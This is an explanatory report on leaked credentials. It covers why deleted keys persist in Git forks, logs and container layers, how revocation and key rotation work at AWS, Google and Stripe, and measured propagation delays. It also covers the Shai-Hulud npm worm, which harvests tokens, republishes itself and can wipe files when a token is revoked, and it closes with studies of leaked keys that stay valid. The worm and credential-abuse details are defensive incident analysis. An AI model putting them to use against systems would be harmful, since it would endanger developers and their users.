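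### Has GitHub changed this?

Forks still work this way. GitHub's current documentation warns that people may still be able to access Git data from any repository in a network after the owner deletes the fork that contained it. It also describes the same split into separate networks when a private repository becomes public.

GitHub still warns that a commit may remain available by its hash after a force push, but it has made such commits slightly harder to find. In October 2025, it cut details from its feed, including the commit counts that Brizinov had used to spot pushes with no new commits. Searchers now have to look up each push separately, but the records that GH Archive saved before the change are unaffected.

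Other code hosts have similar problems. In January 2026, a Bitbucket user called rfeisp asked on a support forum why a commit was still visible when no branch led to it. An employee of Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket, responded by running garbage collection on the repository by hand.

### Messages, logs, packages and images

Copies also survive deletion outside Git. Editing a password out of a GitHub issue (a discussion thread about a bug or task) leaves it in the issue's revision history. SSW's *Remove confidential information from GitHub*, a guide from a software consultancy, therefore tells users to delete the old revisions as well. A deleted chat message may already have gone out in notification emails. Companies often send their logs to a central search system and back them up, so removing a key from the original log file leaves it in the search system and the backups.

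A publisher can withdraw a package from a registry but can't remove it from the computers of people who have installed it. Container images can also retain deleted files because they consist of layers, each of which records changes to the layers below. If a developer adds a file of credentials in one layer and deletes it in the next, the running program can't access the file, but anyone with the image can still extract it from the earlier layer.

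### Why GitHub advises revoking first

GitHub advises revoking the credential first and then considering whether rewriting the history is still worth the disruption. A rewrite gives every commit from the leak onwards a new hash, which breaks any tool that refers to the old hashes. Developers may lose recent work and digital signatures, and reviewers may lose comments on open pull requests. The team may also have to switch off the protections that block force pushes.

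The key can also easily come back. If the colleague in the example updates the old clone in the usual way and then pushes, Git merges the old history into the new one and returns the key to the branch. The manual for git-filter-repo (on Ubuntu Manpages), the tool GitHub recommends for rewriting history, warns about this. It suggests blocking the leaked commit on the server, but few code hosts have a built-in way to do that. GitHub also warns that people with old clones can compare them with the new history and see exactly what the owner wanted to hide.

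To remove the commit completely, the developer needs help from GitHub's support staff. The developer first rewrites the history, persuades the owners of any affected forks to clean or delete them, and makes sure that no branch, tag or fork still leads to the commit. The developer then gives support the repository's name, the number of affected pull requests and the hash of the first changed commit. Support staff remove the pull requests' pointers, run garbage collection and clear the saved pages. Garbage collection will not delete the commit if any pointer to it remains in the network.

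If a credential is in somebody else's repository, the credential's owner can ask GitHub to take it down under a separate policy for high-risk private information. GitHub usually contacts the repository's owner first, giving them a chance to make the requested change or dispute it, and warns that reviewing a request may take some time. Forks aren't included automatically, so the requester has to find and list them. The credential's owner can revoke it without the cooperation of GitHub or the owners of the repository and its forks.

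### When deletion is still worth doing

Deleting a leaked credential reduces the number of people who find it later. Strangers do not immediately use every key on GitHub, and a key is much easier to find in a current file than in a dangling commit. If the owner can't revoke a key at once, perhaps because nobody knows which programs depend on it, hiding it in the meantime is worthwhile, as long as this does not delay the revocation.

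When nobody can be sure that a credential has been revoked everywhere, GitGuardian's *How to remediate sensitive data leaks such as API keys* recommends also taking the repository down as quickly as possible. It gives the examples of passwords and SSH keys (private keys for logging in to servers), which people reuse in many places. An owner who changes a password on one system may forget another that still accepts it. For an ordinary API key, GitGuardian regards the takedown as mostly a matter of reputation for the company that leaked it, because several parties copy GitHub in real time.

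Deletion matters most for leaked information that nobody can revoke, such as customers' personal details or a key to encrypted files that strangers already have. Removing copies is then the main remedy, so rewriting the repository's history and contacting GitHub are easier to justify.

Deletion can solve the problem if the commit has never left the developer's computer. The developer can remove the key from the local history before pushing, and no outsider will have had a chance to copy it unless a backup or file-sharing program has already uploaded the folder. The situation is almost the same when GitHub's push protection, which checks for recognisable credentials, blocks an upload. GitHub's server has received and scanned the files but does not add them to the repository.

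GitHub's *Working with push protection from the command line* tells the developer to remove the secret from every commit that contains it. If the secret is only in the latest commit, the developer can replace that commit with a corrected version. If it first appeared earlier, the developer has to redo the commits from that point on. A new commit that deletes the secret would not be enough, because the next push would also upload the earlier commits, which still contain it.

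## What does revocation do, and how is a credential replaced without an outage?

When an owner revokes a credential, the provider changes its records so that the next check fails. This works best for API keys, because the provider consults its records at every request. Other credentials are harder to revoke, because some are checked without a central record and others work on dozens of separate systems that each need updating.

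### How revocation works for different credentials

An online shop sends its API key with every request to the payment company Stripe, which looks the key up. If the owner has deleted the key from Stripe's list, the request fails with an error, according to Stripe's *API keys*. Owners usually revoke a key on the provider's website, but some providers also accept revocation requests from programs. GitGuardian gives Slack as an example.

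The service that issues a signed token writes in the user's name, permissions and an expiry time, then signs the result with a private key. Any server with the matching public key can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the server can't tell whether someone has revoked the token. If a service issues a one-hour token at 9:00, a thief copies it at 9:10, and the owner reports the theft at 9:15, a server that checks only the signature and expiry time will still accept the token until 10:00.

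The issuer can send its servers a list of tokens to refuse, but then every server has to check the list, which brings back the lookup. It can also replace its signing key and tell the servers to stop trusting the old one. That invalidates every token signed with the old key, so all users have to log in again. If the signing key has leaked, the issuer has to replace it, because a thief could otherwise produce new tokens.

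Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation makes some of its services refuse a token before it expires, for example after an administrator disables the user's account. In one informal test in Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a disabled user could still send requests for nine seconds.

A web certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. It contains the site's public key and the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a site. If the site's private key leaks, a thief who can intercept visitors' traffic can impersonate the site. Installing a new certificate does not prevent this, because browsers may accept the old one until it expires. The owner therefore asks the authority to revoke the old certificate, and the authority adds that certificate's serial number to a public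 list.

Whether that list gets checked depends on the visitor's software. For years, many browsers queried the authority about a certificate while loading the page but loaded it anyway if they got no answer, so a thief who controlled the connection could block the query. Chrome now relies mainly on a built-in list of selected revocations, and Firefox downloads a compressed list that covers far more of them. Many other programs, including common command-line tools, do not check unless configured to.

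SSH keys, which people use to log in to servers, usually have no central provider either. Each server keeps a file of the public keys it accepts for each account. To revoke a leaked SSH key, the owner has to remove its public key from every server and from any other service that accepts it, such as GitHub. A thief can still log in to any server the owner misses.

People who reuse passwords have a similar problem, except that the systems belong to different companies. Someone who used one password for email, a bank and a forum has to change it at all three, because none of these companies can change a password stored by another. They also need a separate new password for each site, or the next leak will again affect all three accounts.

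### Why a revoked key can still work for a while

Large providers check requests on many servers around the world. Each server uses a copy of the records so that it doesn't have to query a central database every time. This also protects customers from network failures. AWS says its regional data centres can keep accepting long-term keys even when they lose contact with the central service. But a revocation has to reach every copy before the key stops working everywhere. Engineers call such a system "eventually consistent".

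The longest measured delay is at Google. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, describes ten trials over two days. In each, he created an API key, deleted it from Google's list, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The delays ranged from almost 8 minutes to almost 23, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, presumably because the requests reached different servers.

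Leon then ran five more trials, sending requests from rented servers in the eastern United States, Europe and Singapore at the same time. Across the whole delay, the median success rate was 22% from Singapore and about 49% from each of the other two places. He could not explain the difference without access to Google's internal systems.

The figure for AWS is much lower. In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae reports a delay of about four seconds for changes that include disabling or deleting an access key, but he does not say how he measured it. Kabinet found a similar delay on AWS after adding a rule that denied a user all access, and ran comparable tests on three other clouds.

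| Change | How long access continued | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key deleted | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon |
| Newer type of key for Google's Gemini AI models deleted | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Google service account key deleted | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Google service account disabled | About 5 seconds | Kabinet |
| AWS access key disabled or deleted | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
| Alibaba Cloud user denied all access | About 7 seconds | Kabinet |
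| Microsoft Azure user disabled | 9 and 14 seconds | Kabinet |

Google can cut off a key for a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, in about five seconds, so the size of its network does not by itself explain the 23 minutes. Leon's figure could be too low, because more frequent requests might have found a server that accepted the key for longer. Aikido, which published his results, sells security software, but he describes his method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so deleted keys may now stop working sooner.

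Kabinet's numbers are rougher. They come from one or a few runs per provider, and the author warns that network delays may have affected them. They also measure how quickly a provider disables an account or applies a new rule, which may differ from how quickly it rejects a deleted key.

Removing a credential's permissions can be slower than revoking it. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes about two minutes to take effect, and a change to group membership can take hours. If a service account key leaks, its owner should therefore delete the key rather than only remove the account from a group.

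Problems at the provider can also lengthen the delay. In December 2023, AWS reported that new and recently changed credentials were taking longer than usual to reach its servers, while existing ones worked normally, according to status messages in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). A key revoked during that incident may have kept working for well over four seconds.

Even four seconds can be enough time for an attacker's program to act. AWS used to let a deleted key create a new key during the delay, so an attacker could have kept access. Agavriloae reported this and AWS blocked it, but at the time of his article an attacker could still make other changes in those few seconds.

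An owner who tests a deleted key once and gets an error cannot be sure it has stopped working everywhere. In Leon's 5% trial, a single request after one minute would probably have been rejected even though some servers still accepted the key. Leon advises owners to assume that a deleted Google API key will work for another 30 minutes and to watch for successful requests during that time. Rejected requests are less informative because Google's usage graph groups those from all deleted keys under one label.

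### Replacing a key step by step

Owners can avoid an outage by keeping the old key and the new one valid at the same time. AWS lets each user have two access keys, so an engineer can switch programs to the new key one by one.

Suppose a photo-printing company wants to replace an AWS key that has not leaked. The times below are invented, but the steps follow AWS's documentation and common practice.

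1. **Monday, 10:00.** The engineer creates a second key. It is active at once, but AWS shows its secret part only this one time, so the engineer saves it straight to the company's vault. If the user had already had two keys, the engineer would have had to delete one first, as AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* explains.
2. **Monday, 10:15.** The engineer looks for every place that uses the old key, searching the code, the vault and the settings of the build server. AWS's logs also show which addresses are sending requests with the key. The search turns up the company's website and its nightly backup program.
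3. **Monday, 14:00.** The engineer tests the new key with a harmless request, because new keys also take time to reach all of AWS's servers. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* recommends checking that a change has spread before live systems depend on it. The engineer then gives the website and the backup program the new key and restarts both.
4. **Tuesday to Friday.** On Tuesday, AWS's record of when each key was last used shows that something used the old key at 02:00. The logs lead to a second backup server that nobody had listed, and the engineer updates it. By Friday there have been no further uses.
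5. **The next Monday, 10:00.** The engineer deactivates the old key, choosing a time when colleagues are at work to notice problems. At 10:20, a program that sends invoices once a month fails. The engineer reactivates the key, gives the invoice program the new one, and deactivates the old key again at 11:00.
6. **The following month.** The engineer waits until the invoice program and every other monthly task have run with the old key switched off.
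7. **After the monthly tasks.** The engineer deletes the old key. AWS asks for the key's ID as confirmation, and nobody can recover the key afterwards.

Deactivation comes before deletion because either step will break a program that still needs the old key, but only deactivation can be undone. An AWS blog post gives the same reason, that the owner can quickly re-enable the key if something goes wrong. If the engineer had deleted the key on the second Monday, the invoices would have waited until somebody found the program's settings and installed the new key.

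Deleting the key once the waiting period is over prevents an administrator from reactivating it by mistake. It also prevents an intruder with administrator access from reactivating it, and frees one of the user's two key slots for the next rotation.

Reactivating the key is riskier if it has leaked, because that restores access for the thief as well as the invoice program. In that case, the engineer should leave the key off and repair the program, unless the outage is serious enough to justify exposing the account again.

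Stripe's "Rotate key" button creates a new key and lets the owner choose when the old one expires. Google lets users restore a deleted API key, so deletion there is closer to AWS's deactivation. Databases often allow only one password per account, so engineers create a second account with the same permissions, move programs to it, and disable the original.

*Rotate API keys*, from Paddle, another payment company, suggests setting up a program with both keys so that it uses the old one if the new one fails. This keeps the program running, but it can also hide a mistake, such as a mistyped new key, until somebody revokes the old one. The owner still needs to check the logs before then.

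Finding every program that uses a key is usually the hardest part. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a widely used cheat sheet on managing secrets. Infisical, which sells software for storing secrets, points out that the cheat sheet barely covers the work of searching several storage systems during an incident. Infisical benefits if companies want a single system, but the problem is real, because an engineer can't safely switch off a key without knowing what depends on it.

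A central store makes the later steps easier. If programs fetch a password from the store each time they connect, the engineer can change it in one place and they get the new one the next time they connect. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* describes this method and notes an exception for programs that cache credentials. A program that reads the password only when it starts keeps using the old one until it restarts.

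Replacing keys regularly also helps. AWS recommends replacing access keys at least every 90 days. Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* says that regular replacement helps a company learn where it uses its keys and prepare for a leak. A company that replaced a key last month probably has a recent list of the programs that depend on it.

### Revoke first or replace first?

After a leak, the owner may not be able to wait a week. Revoking the key first locks out any thief but also stops every program that still needs it. If the owner replaces the key first, those programs keep running, but a thief can use the old key until it is revoked.

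Official advice conflicts on whether to revoke an exposed key before or after creating its replacement. Paddle tells customers to revoke it first, even if that makes the changeover less smooth. Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys* tells them to create the new key first, keep the old one long enough to test the replacement, and then delete the old one. According to Keyfactor's *NIST Standards for Private Key Management*, NIST calls for private keys to be revoked immediately when an organisation suspects a compromise.

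One GitGuardian guide makes revocation the first step, while another advises teams to find out what will break before they revoke anything, because downtime can do more harm than some leaks. GitGuardian's *Public Secret Remediation Overview* resolves the conflict by dividing secrets by risk. For a high-risk secret, it allows two to five minutes to find out what the secret gives access to, five to ten to revoke it and create a new one, and another 15 to 30 to update programs. For a lower-risk secret, it recommends replacing the secret before revoking it.

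The choice comes down to which option is likely to cost more. Suppose that revoking first would stop a service for T hours, at a cost of C per hour. Replacing first would leave the key open for about the same time, with a probability p that a thief uses it and causes damage H. The owner should revoke first if

p × H > C × T

The key's scope largely determines H, and evidence of use affects p. If the log shows requests that nobody can explain, p is close to 1. A clean log lowers p only a little, because copying the key leaves no trace.

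A quick replacement shortens the outage if the old credential is revoked first, but it also shortens the time a thief has if revocation waits, so speed alone does not determine which order is better. The risk may also be highest right after the leak, since harvesters often try AWS keys from public GitHub repositories within minutes.

An owner who sees unexplained use of a key should revoke it at once, unless stopping the service could endanger people. GitHub also tells companies to put containment first when an attacker still seems to have access. Even without such evidence, the owner should revoke the key before replacing it if outsiders could have copied it and it gives access to money, personal data or administrator functions. The main exception is a service whose downtime would cost more than the likely theft. If the key has a narrow scope, the owner can replace it first but should set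 a deadline for revoking the old one.

The response should also be no wider than the leak requires. GitHub lets some companies delete all their users' tokens and keys in one action, but warns that this breaks automated programs and should be reserved for major incidents. If the leak affected only one person, revoking that person's credentials is less disruptive.

Sometimes the owner can avoid most of the conflict by restricting the leaked key. Stripe lets customers limit a key to certain internet addresses. If the shop's servers have fixed addresses, the owner can block requests from everywhere else while installing the replacement. This won't stop a thief who is already inside one of those servers, and it will block any legitimate program whose address the owner left out.

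### A payment key

A developer might push an online shop's payment key to a public GitHub repository and notice ten minutes later. If it is an unrestricted Stripe key, a thief could use it to create charges, issue refunds to themselves and read customer data. The shop would bear the losses, according to a notice Stripe updated in August 2026.

Suppose the shop takes $600 an hour, replacing the key would take an hour, and a thief could cause $30,000 of damage. Revoking the key first would cost up to $600 in sales, so it is cheaper if the chance of theft during that hour is above 2%. There is little measured evidence on how quickly strangers use Stripe keys, but Stripe says that scrapers are likely to pick up keys in public repositories and that people reshare them on hacker forums. The chance of theft therefore seems likely to exceed 2%. Lost sales are also easier to recover from than stolen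 customer data.

The developer should therefore create a new key, which takes seconds, and immediately delete the old one. Stripe says the deletion takes effect at once. The checkout stays closed until the developer has installed the new key and made a successful test payment. The developer must also keep the new key out of the settings file that caused the leak, or the next push will expose it too.

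A retailer that takes $1 million an hour might reasonably choose differently. If its log shows no unexplained use, it could restrict the old key to its own servers' addresses and follow Stripe's procedure with a short overlap. It would still need somebody to watch the log and delete the old key at the first suspicious request.

### A read-only test key

Now suppose the developer leaks a key that can only read data in a Stripe sandbox, a test environment separate from the live account. A stranger could see invented customers and orders but couldn't charge anyone or issue a refund. Revoking the key at once might stop the company's automated tests and delay a release, so the developer can replace it first and revoke the old one by the end of the next day. If nobody else uses the key, it is simpler to revoke it immediately.

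Mozilla's *Rotating Secrets* uses the example of a Stripe test key leaked in a GitHub comment. It tells staff to remove the key from the comment first, then rotate it if it is still valid. That order does little harm with a test key, but it would give a thief extra time to use a live payment key.

Before treating the leak as minor, the developer should confirm that the key belongs to a sandbox. Stripe's live secret keys start with "sk_live_" or "rk_live_", regardless of what they are called in a settings file. The developer should also check that nobody has copied real customer records into the sandbox.

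A live key that can only read data needs more urgent treatment. Stripe gives the example of a company that lets an outside firm monitor payment disputes with a key that can only read dispute records. A thief with that key couldn't take money, but could copy the records before the company revoked the key.

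## What damage remains after a credential has been revoked?

Revoking a credential stops whoever holds it from using it again, but does not undo what they did with it before. An intruder who had a company's cloud key for an hour may have copied customer records, started servers at the company's expense, created a second key and altered the software the company sends to customers.

### What an intruder can keep

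In 2016, intruders used an AWS key to copy data on more than 57 million Uber users around the world, according to SecurityWeek's *25 Million U.S. Individuals Impacted by 2016 Uber Hack*. An Uber engineer had put the key in a GitHub repository. The repository was private, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, which investigated the breach, although Demir and colleagues describe the code as public. Uber let engineers open it from their personal GitHub accounts and did not require a second login step. The intruders said they got in with passwords exposed in other companies' breaches. Within a month, they had downloaded 25.6 million names with email addresses, 22.1 million names with mobile numbers and 607,000 names with driver's licence numbers from US riders and drivers alone.

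Uber learned of the breach that November, when an attacker contacted the company. It paid the intruders $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme and, according to the FTC's revised complaint, did not tell the regulator or the public for a year. Revoking the key could prevent further downloads, but the intruders already had the files.

Servers that a thief started with a leaked key keep running after the key is revoked, because they no longer need it. They add to the bill until somebody finds them and shuts them down.

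An intruder with administrator rights can create new users and keys. The provider treats each of these as a separate credential, so they still work after the owner revokes the stolen one.

A session can stay active after the credential used to start it has been revoked. On AWS, a program can exchange a long-term key for temporary credentials that last up to 36 hours, and deleting the key does not cancel them. The owner has to block the user or role that the temporary credentials belong to, or wait for them to expire. Many websites keep a browser logged in after the user changes the password, unless the user also signs out of all devices.

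Sometimes the intruder can steal the replacement credentials too. In late February 2026, attackers took a powerful access token from the build system of Trivy, a free security scanner. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but on 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner. Aqua Security (2026), the company behind Trivy, says the team missed some credentials, which still worked. A public advisory, OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, adds that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so the attackers could have used one of them to read the new ones. Replacing credentials gradually prevents outages in a planned rotation, but it is dangerous while an intruder can still read where the new ones are stored.

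### Decryption and signing keys

Revocation helps least with a decryption key, because no provider checks the key when someone uses it. Suppose a thief copies a company's encrypted backups in March and finds the key in June. The company can re-encrypt its backups with a new key, which protects any copies made after that, but the old key still opens the March copy.

A website's leaked private key can also expose recorded traffic, even after revocation. In older versions of HTTPS, the browser could use the site's public key to encrypt the secret that protected the connection. Anyone who had recorded that traffic and later obtained the private key could read it. The current version uses temporary keys for each connection, so the site's private key cannot decrypt recordings of those connections.

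GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public logs of web certificates. About 4.5% matched a certificate from a trusted authority, and half of those certificates were valid when their keys leaked. GitGuardian estimates that leaks compromise more than 4,000 certificates a year.

Developers use signing keys to show that a release comes from them and that nobody has altered it. A thief's signature is indistinguishable from the owner's. If a signing key was exposed from January to June and then revoked, users know to stop trusting it, but they still can't tell which releases from those six months are genuine. Earlier releases may be in doubt too, because a thief can often backdate a signature. An independent timestamp, or a copy saved before January, can show that a release predates the exposure. Without such evidence, the owner has to check each release against its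 source code and sign the good ones again with a new key. According to the cloud security company Wiz, the secrets stolen in the Trivy attack included GPG keys, which developers commonly use for signing.

The private key to a cryptocurrency wallet is also a signing key, since it authorises payments. No provider can revoke it, so the owner's only remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

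### The Shai-Hulud attacks

Shai-Hulud, named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, is a worm, meaning a malicious program that spreads by itself. It appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a government alert, describes how it used each victim's credentials to reach the next:

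1. A developer or build server installs an infected package, and the malicious code runs.
2. The code searches the machine for credentials, such as GitHub tokens and cloud keys.
3. It sends what it finds to the attacker and also publishes it in a public GitHub repository.
4. It logs in to npm as the victim and adds itself to the victim's own packages, which other people then install.

Revoking the victim's npm token stops the worm from publishing more infected releases from that account. By then, other people may have installed the earlier releases, and the worm may have collected their tokens too.

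A second version of the Shai-Hulud worm began spreading on 24 November 2025. If it found no GitHub token on a machine, it used one it had stolen from an earlier victim and published, and uploaded the new victim's data to the earlier victim's account. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) explains that a company could therefore find nothing unusual in its own GitHub account while its secrets were public in a stranger's.

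GitGuardian reanalysed the stolen data with its own scanner and found 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and the caches of programming tools, so deleting one copy would have left about seven others for the worm to find. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100.

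Wiz counted up to 400,000 unique secrets in the worm's scan results, but only about 2.5% were verified, and more than half of those were tokens that expire quickly. GitGuardian's smaller count is therefore a better guide to how many secrets the worm took. GitGuardian identified 59% of the infected machines as build servers, while Wiz found that only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines. By either measure, most of the victims were shared systems, where a single token may give access to a whole team's work.

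Owners and providers had revoked more than 95% of the stolen GitHub tokens and more than 90% of the npm tokens by 28 December, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. But only about half of the cloud credentials had stopped working, and more than 200 keys for AI services were still valid.

Stolen credentials probably led to a theft from users of Trust Wallet's browser extension, which stores cryptocurrency. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the worm exposed the developers' GitHub secrets, which gave the attacker the extension's source code and the key for publishing it in Google's Chrome Web Store. The attacker uploaded a malicious update directly, bypassing the company's usual review. The update stole the private keys to users' wallets, and the thieves took about $8.5 million, according to *Explained* (Behnke, 2026). Trust Wallet reported the thefts on 25 December,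 a month after the outbreak. Revoking the store key after the update could not recover the money, though revoking it earlier would have blocked this route.

The worm also kept infecting machines after its removal from npm. For a month, it created 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data a day. Wiz traced more than 90% of these late infections to version 1.0.1 of one code editor extension. The extension's registry had withdrawn that version and gone back to 1.0.0, but editors update only to a higher version number, so the malicious copy stayed installed. On 24 December, the extension's developers published a clean version 1.1.0, and within five days new infections had fallen to a handful a day. About 5% of the late infections came from companies' private copies of the npm registry and from packages saved on their own machines. Anyone who replaced a stolen token on a machine that was still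 infected risked having the new one stolen too.

Further waves followed in 2026. On 11 May, the worm spread to 169 npm packages in a day, according to Unit 42. The next day somebody published its source code, so other attackers could copy it. A week later, attackers took over one maintainer's account and published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. In August, a wave that began with the caching packages keyv and cacheable reached more than 400 packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives two billion as the packages' normal monthly installs. The number of infected machines would be far lower, since most of those installs would not have fetched a malicious version.

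### When revoking a token can destroy files

Some versions of the Shai-Hulud worm can damage an infected machine when they lose access. GitLab (2025) found that the November version was programmed to wipe the user's files if it had no working GitHub token and no npm token. Revoking one victim's GitHub token might not have triggered the deletion, because the worm could use another victim's. GitLab mainly worried that GitHub and npm might cut off thousands of infected machines at once and trigger the deletion on them.

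The May 2026 version of the malware used the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds for 24 hours and deleted the user's home folder if GitHub rejected it, so revoking that one token could trigger the deletion. Unit 42 found this in its analysis, and *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the software company Infinum's account of its own response, describes the same program. The August version ran a command that the attacker could change remotely, so nobody could tell in advance what it would do, according to Marinho's *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026). In October, Antipov's *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (2026) reported that revoking a stolen key could again cause files to be destroyed, this time after the worm had infected an official package from the company Tensorlake.

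GitLab and Marinho describe what the code was written to do, but neither reports a machine that lost its files. The risk is still serious enough to change the order of the response when malware has run on a machine. Marinho advises disconnecting the machine from the network without switching it off, copying the evidence, removing the malware, and only then revoking the tokens, starting with npm's. A disconnected machine receives no response from GitHub, so the malware cannot detect that the token has stopped working.

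Waiting until the machine is clean gives the thief more time to use the stolen tokens. Marinho's reasoning implies that the owner could revoke them from an uninfected computer as soon as every infected machine is offline. The remedy that Rapid7 (2026) lists for the May attack also requires only isolation before revocation. Revoking at that point is still risky, because the same token may be on an infected machine that nobody has found yet. The infected machines must also stay offline until somebody has removed the malware.

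Disconnecting an infected machine from the network may not be safe with every version of the malware. The November 2025 version was designed to delete files when it could reach neither GitHub nor npm, so disconnecting might have triggered the deletion. Responders should identify the version before disconnecting if they can do so quickly. Suspending an infected virtual machine stops every program on it and preserves its memory.

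None of this applies to a key that someone pushed to GitHub by mistake, because no malware is set to act when the key stops working.

### What to examine besides the key

The review should cover the whole time the credential was exposed, not only the time since somebody noticed. Demir and colleagues found that the credentials they found on websites had been exposed for an average of 12 months. AWS's standard event history goes back only 90 days and does not show who read individual stored files. A company that had not set up fuller logging before the leak may be unable to tell whether a thief copied its data, and should plan as if one did.

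The responder should also list every other secret that the leaked credential could have exposed. If it gave access to a private repository, any keys in that repository need revoking too. After a malware infection like Shai-Hulud, the list should include every secret stored on the infected machine. Marinho recommends rebuilding affected build servers from scratch, since the malware may have left more behind than the known traces.

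The responder should next look for users, keys and login sessions that nobody can explain, and for existing accounts that have gained new permissions. Unit 42 also recommends checking GitHub for unexpected repositories and automated tasks. The November worm could register an infected machine as a build server for a repository under the victim's GitHub account, which could let the attacker keep access after the victim had replaced the token.

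Finally, the owner has to check every release published since the credential first leaked. A valid signature does not prove that a release is safe. In May 2026, the worm published packages with genuine signed records of where they were built, because it had taken over the real build system. Marinho adds that the August attack left the library's own code unchanged, so comparing only that code would have missed the malicious files added beside it.

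Companies that use their own packages can reinfect themselves during the clean-up. The incident response firm Sygnia has seen victims restore systems from software the worm had altered, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026). Sygnia advises rebuilding from trusted sources. If customers have already installed a bad release, the package's owner should publish a clean one with a higher version number, as the developers of the code editor extension did.

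## Why do so many leaked credentials stay valid?

Owners and providers revoke some leaked credentials within days, but many keep working for years. GitGuardian has retested a group of credentials that it found in public GitHub commits and confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

These percentages apply only to credentials that a test in 2022 showed were valid. They exclude credentials that the owner had already revoked and those that an outsider can't test, such as the password to a database inside a company's network. The heading in GitGuardian's report that says 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid is therefore too broad. The company doesn't say how many credentials were in the group or how many of them opened anything valuable. In a separate analysis of leaks from 2022 to 2024, GitGuardian lists database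 passwords and keys to Google's, Amazon's and Tencent's clouds among the credentials that still work, though some of these could belong to abandoned student projects.

The retest suggests that a credential that is still valid after the first few years is likely to stay valid for another year. Fewer than one in ten of the credentials that worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later. Some of those had probably expired or belonged to closed accounts, so owners may have revoked even fewer.

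### The first months after a leak

In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon of Truffle Security tracked 10,000 working credentials from the day they leaked on public GitHub in autumn 2023, checking each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked. Most owners who revoked a key did so in the first three days. Leon stopped checking after a month, so the data can't show that the remaining keys were "never" revoked, but GitGuardian's retest suggests that many of them would have stayed valid much longer.

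Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes a later scan of GitLab and Bitbucket, which get less attention from researchers. The scan, in autumn 2025, found more than 22,000 working credentials. The company reported them to users and providers, but six months later 80.9% still worked. AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on the other two sites, a difference the company attributes to GitHub's arrangement for reporting leaked keys to their providers.

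### What owners did after a warning

Demir and colleagues made the closest measurement of what happens after someone tells an owner that a credential has leaked. They scanned a September 2025 archive of everything a browser downloads when it opens the front pages of 10 million websites. They found about 2 million strings that looked like credentials for 14 providers. Only 1,748 (0.09%) worked, and these appeared on 9,804 websites.

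The low percentage is mostly due to GitHub tokens. The scanner's pattern for them matched any 40-character string of a common type, and web pages use such strings for many other purposes. Among credentials with more distinctive formats, 283 of 1,515 AWS keys and 277 of 654 Stripe keys worked. The researchers think the rest were real keys that had been revoked or replaced. If so, owners and providers do deal with many leaks, and studies that count only valid credentials leave those cases out.

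To estimate how long the 1,748 credentials had been public, the researchers looked for them in nine snapshots of the web from the previous five years. The average exposure was 12 months, and the longest was 60. The average is higher than it would be if it included short exposures that ended before September 2025. But the credentials it does include were still public when the measurement stopped, so their full exposures were longer than the study could record.

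The researchers then emailed the websites' operators, and in some cases the outside companies whose code had exposed a key. More than half of the 9,746 emails bounced, but the operators of 1,729 websites received at least one. Each email recommended removing the credential from the site and revoking it, and the researchers sent a reminder a week later.

| Days after the first email | Credentials still on websites | Credentials still valid |
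|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 | 706 | 865 |
| 172 | 1,019 | 660 |

In two weeks, operators removed 50% of the exposed credentials, but only 26% stopped working. These percentages are based on different totals, probably because Alibaba, RazorPay and Twilio blocked the researchers' validity checks. The warning emails almost certainly caused most of the removals, since only about 10% of credentials disappeared in the first month of exposure when nobody sent a warning. The emails' effect on revocations is less clear because the researchers also contacted providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, which may have revoked some keys themselves.

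By day 172, the number of valid credentials had fallen further, to 660, but the number on websites had risen again. The researchers suspect that companies republished keys by accident. A developer might delete a key from a published file but leave it in the settings used to build the site, so the next update puts it back. Republishing a revoked key does no harm, but a key that was only deleted becomes available to strangers again.

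Website operators' responses differed by provider. They removed 71% of exposed OpenAI keys within two weeks, 62% of Stripe keys and 57% of GitHub tokens, but only 20% of keys for Bitly, which shortens web addresses. AWS keys had the most revocations (122, or 55%), while only one Bitly key and one token for the messaging service Telegram stopped working. The share of websites that removed a credential without revoking it was especially large for OpenAI, GitHub, Slack, Telegram and the mailing service Mailchimp.

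Demir and colleagues suggest three reasons why removal was so much more common. Some operators may have thought removal was enough. Others may have regarded the key as unused or harmless, and some may have used the same key for several purposes, which would make it hard to replace. They did not test these explanations against one another.

### The leak at CISA

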